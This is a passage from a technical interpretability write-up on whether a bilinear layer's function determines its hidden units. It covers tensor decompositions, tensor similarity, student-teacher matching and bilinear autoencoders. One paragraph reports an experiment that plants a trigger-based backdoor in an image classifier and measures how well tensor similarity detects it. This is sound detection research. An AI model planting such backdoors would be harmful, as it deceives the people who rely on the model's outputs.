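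For a layer's function, the same construction works for only half as many units. In S, the matrix E_r of a unit with two different input vectors has rank 2, so each unit adds at most 4 to the rank of the matrix built from three slices, and the limit falls from 3n/2 to 3n/4 units. With more slices, the limit approaches n.

Other algorithms for T work for widths up to order n^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the vectors are random and independent. For n = 512, n^1.5 is about 11,600, above the 2,048 units of a TinyStories layer. But the guarantees hold only for sufficiently large n, and trained vectors are neither random nor independent. So at an expansion factor of 4, the tensor of a large layer determines its hidden units if they are generic, but no general efficient method is known for finding them.

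We can still study a trained layer despite this, since its weights already give one set of units. But it matters when a search for other units fails, because there may be no other units or the algorithm may have been unable to find them.

### Measuring how closely two functions agree

To apply any of these results to two trained layers, we need the distance between their functions. The tensor similarity of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues provides it, in its simplest form as the cosine between the two symmetrised tensors. If we scale the tensors to the same length, a similarity s means that

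‖S̃ − S‖ = √(2(1 − s)) ‖S‖.

A similarity of 0.99 thus corresponds to a difference of 14%. With κ = 10, keeping the combined change in the units below 10% of the length of S would require a difference of at most 1%, or a similarity of at least 0.99995. This calculation does not account for distant alternatives.

The version that they use as their main measure also accounts for how often different inputs occur under a standard Gaussian distribution. For two layers without biases,

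E[f(x)·f̃(x)] = 2⟨S, S̃⟩ + Σ_a tr(S_a) tr(S̃_a),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Dividing by the corresponding lengths of the two tensors gives the cosine similarity of the outputs over all Gaussian inputs, calculated exactly and without sampling.

Their experiments show that tensor similarity detects changes in a function that ordinary tests miss. They trained a bilinear classifier on SVHN, a dataset of street photographs of house numbers, and then added a backdoor by labelling every image marked with a small black diamond as a 9. The backdoor worked on 96% of the marked images, while test accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. They then measured the separation between training checkpoints from before and after the backdoor, defined as the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a separation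 of 0.09, comparing the stored weight matrices gave 0.15, and tensor similarity gave 0.24. Restricting tensor similarity to the output for the digit 9 raised the separation to 0.43. Comparing outputs on marked images gave 0.62, but this requires knowing the trigger.

In another experiment, a bilinear layer learned to add two numbers modulo 113. The similarity between checkpoints showed that the function kept changing after accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to 100%.

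They also checked whether tensor similarity predicts agreement on non-Gaussian inputs. Small bilinear layers learned to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawn from nine distributions. The correlation between tensor similarity and the cosine similarity of the actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions. It was 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. That number is almost never the second-largest, so many weights barely affect the output that matters but still contribute to the tensor.

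None of these experiments compares hidden units. In the task with four numbers, such a comparison would not have been meaningful, because the layers had 32 units for four inputs and presumably four outputs, and the limit from counting at that size is four units. Two of these layers could have completely different units even with a tensor similarity of exactly 1.

### Evidence from repeated training

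Pearce and colleagues found similar top eigenvectors across five MNIST training runs. This reflects similar functions, but the runs may not have similar hidden units. Even a cosine of 0.9, at the upper end of their range, is an angle of 26°, so the functions were not the same. They also found similar top eigenvectors in models of different sizes, whose hidden units we can't pair one to one.

If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the function can rotate their eigenvectors by a large angle while the units barely move, so different eigenvectors would not show that the units differ.

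Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) give a closer comparison of individual quadratic terms in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*. They trained autoencoders on activations of the language model Qwen 3.5. Each latent, or dictionary entry, computes a quadratic form xᵀW_i x of the activation vector x, and the autoencoder uses these numbers to reconstruct the matrix xxᵀ. A penalty encourages each latent to respond to few inputs. They compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of this penalty. Overall similarity was above 90% for similar strengths, but individual latents, matched one to one, agreed by only 15–50%.

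Part of this disagreement is expected. If we write the matrices W_i as the rows of a large matrix 𝒲, the reconstruction depends only on 𝒲ᵀ𝒲, which stays the same when we replace 𝒲 with Q𝒲 for any rotation Q. Without further constraints, the latents are therefore as arbitrary as the units of a purely linear layer, and only the sparsity penalty selects among them.

One type of autoencoder in the study does not have this freedom. Its latents square single projections, so that W_i = w_i w_iᵀ, and most rotations would violate this constraint. The product 𝒲ᵀ𝒲 is then a sum of fourth powers,

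Σ_i w_i ⊗ w_i ⊗ w_i ⊗ w_i,

and the theorem on symmetric tensors by Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven implies that generic sums of this kind have only one decomposition over a wide range of sizes. Yet Dooms and colleagues report that latents varied significantly across penalties for these autoencoders as well, though less than for those that combine several squares in one latent. This fits the possibility that functions can be quite similar while their terms differ, even when exact agreement would determine the terms. It is only indirect evidence about bilinear layers in networks. The autoencoders had different training objectives, and an agreement of 90% is far from the accuracy that a moderate condition number would require.

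### Training a second layer to match the first

A more direct test would train a second layer, the student, to compute the same function as a trained layer of equal width, the teacher. The student would start from random weights and minimise ½‖S̃ − S‖², which depends only on the weights of both layers. For a TinyStories layer, 100,000 training steps would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, which one graphics processor could easily do. Neither Pearce and colleagues nor Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues report such a test.

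To compare the units afterwards, we compute the cosine between every teacher contribution p_r ⊗ E_r and every student contribution p̃_s ⊗ Ẽ_s. The inner products are the terms of the double sum for ⟨S, S̃⟩ that we used with the Jacobian. Trivial changes within a unit don't affect the cosines. We then choose the one-to-one matching with the largest total cosine. Matching rows of W with rows of W̃ instead would miss units that store their two input vectors in the opposite order.

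The final error determines how to interpret the matches. If the student reproduces S almost exactly with different units, the layer's units are poorly determined, and the layer's condition number can help show whether the alternatives are close to the teacher or far from it. If the error remains large, the student may be stuck, and its units are not evidence for or against uniqueness. Starting the student close to the teacher avoids this problem but finds only nearby alternatives.

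Random teachers would serve as controls for this test. For a teacher with 16 inputs, 16 outputs and 64 units, parameter counting predicts a continuum of alternative decompositions, so a student could reach zero error with different units. A teacher with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and 256 units has the same expansion factor, but the general theorems predict that generic units are identified. If students with very small error recovered the units only in the second case, the test would be reliable enough to apply to a trained layer.

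### Inputs that cover only part of the space

Matching S requires the student to agree with the teacher on every possible input, but a layer inside a network receives only the vectors that earlier layers produce. If these fill a subspace of k dimensions, the function on them depends only on the parts of w_r and v_r inside that subspace. The uniqueness conditions then apply to those parts, with k in place of n.

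For a layer with 512 outputs and 2,048 units, counting free numbers rules out generic identification when k is below 72. The combined theorem of Blomenhofer and Casarotti with Massarenti and Mella guarantees generic identification from k = 85 upwards. In practice, inputs often vary at least a little in every direction, but much more in some than in others. We can account for this by multiplying each input vector by the square root of the matrix E[xxᵀ] before computing κ. This gives little weight to directions in which the inputs hardly vary, which can make κ much larger.

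Inputs may also satisfy a quadratic equation without lying in a subspace. For example, normalisation can fix ‖x‖² at a constant c. If the layer has no biases, its outputs on these inputs still determine the function, as we saw. If it has biases, we can add u(‖x‖² − c) to the function, for any vector u, without changing the outputs on these inputs. Whether a layer of the same width can compute one of these altered functions depends on the original layer's weights.

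The modular addition task is a more extreme case. The layer has 226 inputs, of which two are 1, one for each number, and the rest are 0. Ignoring biases and normalisation, each output for a pair (i, j) is S_ii + S_jj + 2S_ij, where S is the symmetric matrix of that output. S has 25,651 free entries, but there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers. An entry that links two different values of the first number never affects the output.

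This layer has 64 hidden units, few enough for simultaneous diagonalisation of S to identify them if they are generic. The method requires the layer's 128 input vectors to be linearly independent, and training may make them dependent. Networks learn to solve this task with waves of particular frequencies, and each frequency provides a sine and a cosine for each of the two numbers. Input vectors built from k frequencies therefore span at most 4k dimensions, apart from constant terms, so they can be independent only if the layer uses about 32 or more of the 56 available frequencies. A layer that uses five would in effect have about 20 inputs for its 64 units.

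### Changes that other layers can compensate

Even with unrestricted inputs, the function of a whole network may not determine the function of each layer. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a shared vector that later layers read. Suppose one unit in layer 3 and one in layer 4 read directions that nothing in between changes, and that nothing in between reads their outputs. If we ignore normalisation, swapping the two units changes the function each layer computes but leaves the layer widths and the network's function the same.

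For simpler networks, Usevich and colleagues prove a localisation theorem that reduces questions about a deep network to questions about pairs of successive weight matrices. The network alternates linear maps with units that raise their input to a fixed power. Let d₀ be the number of inputs, d₁ to d_{L−1} the hidden widths and d_L the number of outputs. For each hidden layer ℓ, consider a network with that layer's d_ℓ units, d_{ℓ+1} outputs and only

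min(d₀, …, d_{ℓ−1})

inputs. If the units of each of these small networks are finitely identified for generic weights, so are the units of the whole deep network. The number of inputs is the smallest earlier width because information that a narrow layer has removed cannot reappear later.

The proof adds one layer at a time and shows that the Jacobian keeps its largest possible rank. As a result, a squaring network has finitely identified units if its widths never increase, every hidden layer has at least two units, and there are at least two outputs. Wider layers can also follow a narrow one. With stronger uniqueness theorems for tensors, a squaring layer after a bottleneck of width d can have up to d(d − 1)/2 units, or 130,816 for d = 512.

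The theorem does not cover transformers with bilinear layers. It assumes that each unit computes a power of a single projection, and that the network has no attention or skip connections. It also assumes that the matrix between two hidden layers is generic. If two layers of 2,048 units each are connected through 512 dimensions, that matrix has rank at most 512, so it is not generic, because almost all 2,048 × 2,048 matrices have full rank.

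Within its range, the theorem proves only finite identifiability. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that generic deep networks under the same assumptions have only one set of units, but they show that this cannot hold for all particular weights. Their example has the outputs

(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)².

One network computes x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂² and then squares them. Another computes x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂, squares both, and subtracts the second square from the first to get the second output. The two networks compute the same function with different units, even though each pair of successive weight matrices in either network is unique among squaring networks.

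For deep networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute tensor similarity after symmetrising each layer separately, since symmetrising the whole network's tensor would require writing it out in full. Networks with a similarity of 1 still compute the same function up to a positive factor, but networks that compute the same function can have a similarity below 1. The two networks in the example above have the same output on every input, yet their cosine after layerwise symmetrisation is 4/√96, or about 0.41.

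### Identified units and interpretability

A unit that the function determines, even robustly, may still combine several things that a person would describe separately. Suppose that a layer should multiply a negation signal x₁ by each of two sentiment signals, x₂ and x₃, and write both results in the same output direction p. One unit is enough, because

p x₁x₂ + p x₁x₃ = p x₁(x₂ + x₃).

If the layer has no spare units, the function may well determine this combined unit. Separating it into the two products would require another unit, and the decomposition would no longer be unique.

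A single concept can also need more than one unit. Each product depends on only two directions of the input, but the latents of Dooms and colleagues that combine several squares often depended on more. Most were well approximated in five dimensions, but some needed more. A bilinear layer may therefore need several units to compute such a latent, none of which has a clear meaning by itself.

Pearce and colleagues do not guarantee that an eigenvector represents a single concept, nor does uniqueness guarantee this for a hidden unit. They suggest decomposing the layer's tensor with sparse dictionary learning, which would favour terms active on few inputs and would not require the terms to be orthogonal. The dictionary could contain more terms than the layer has hidden units, and its terms would depend on the sparsity penalty as well as the function.
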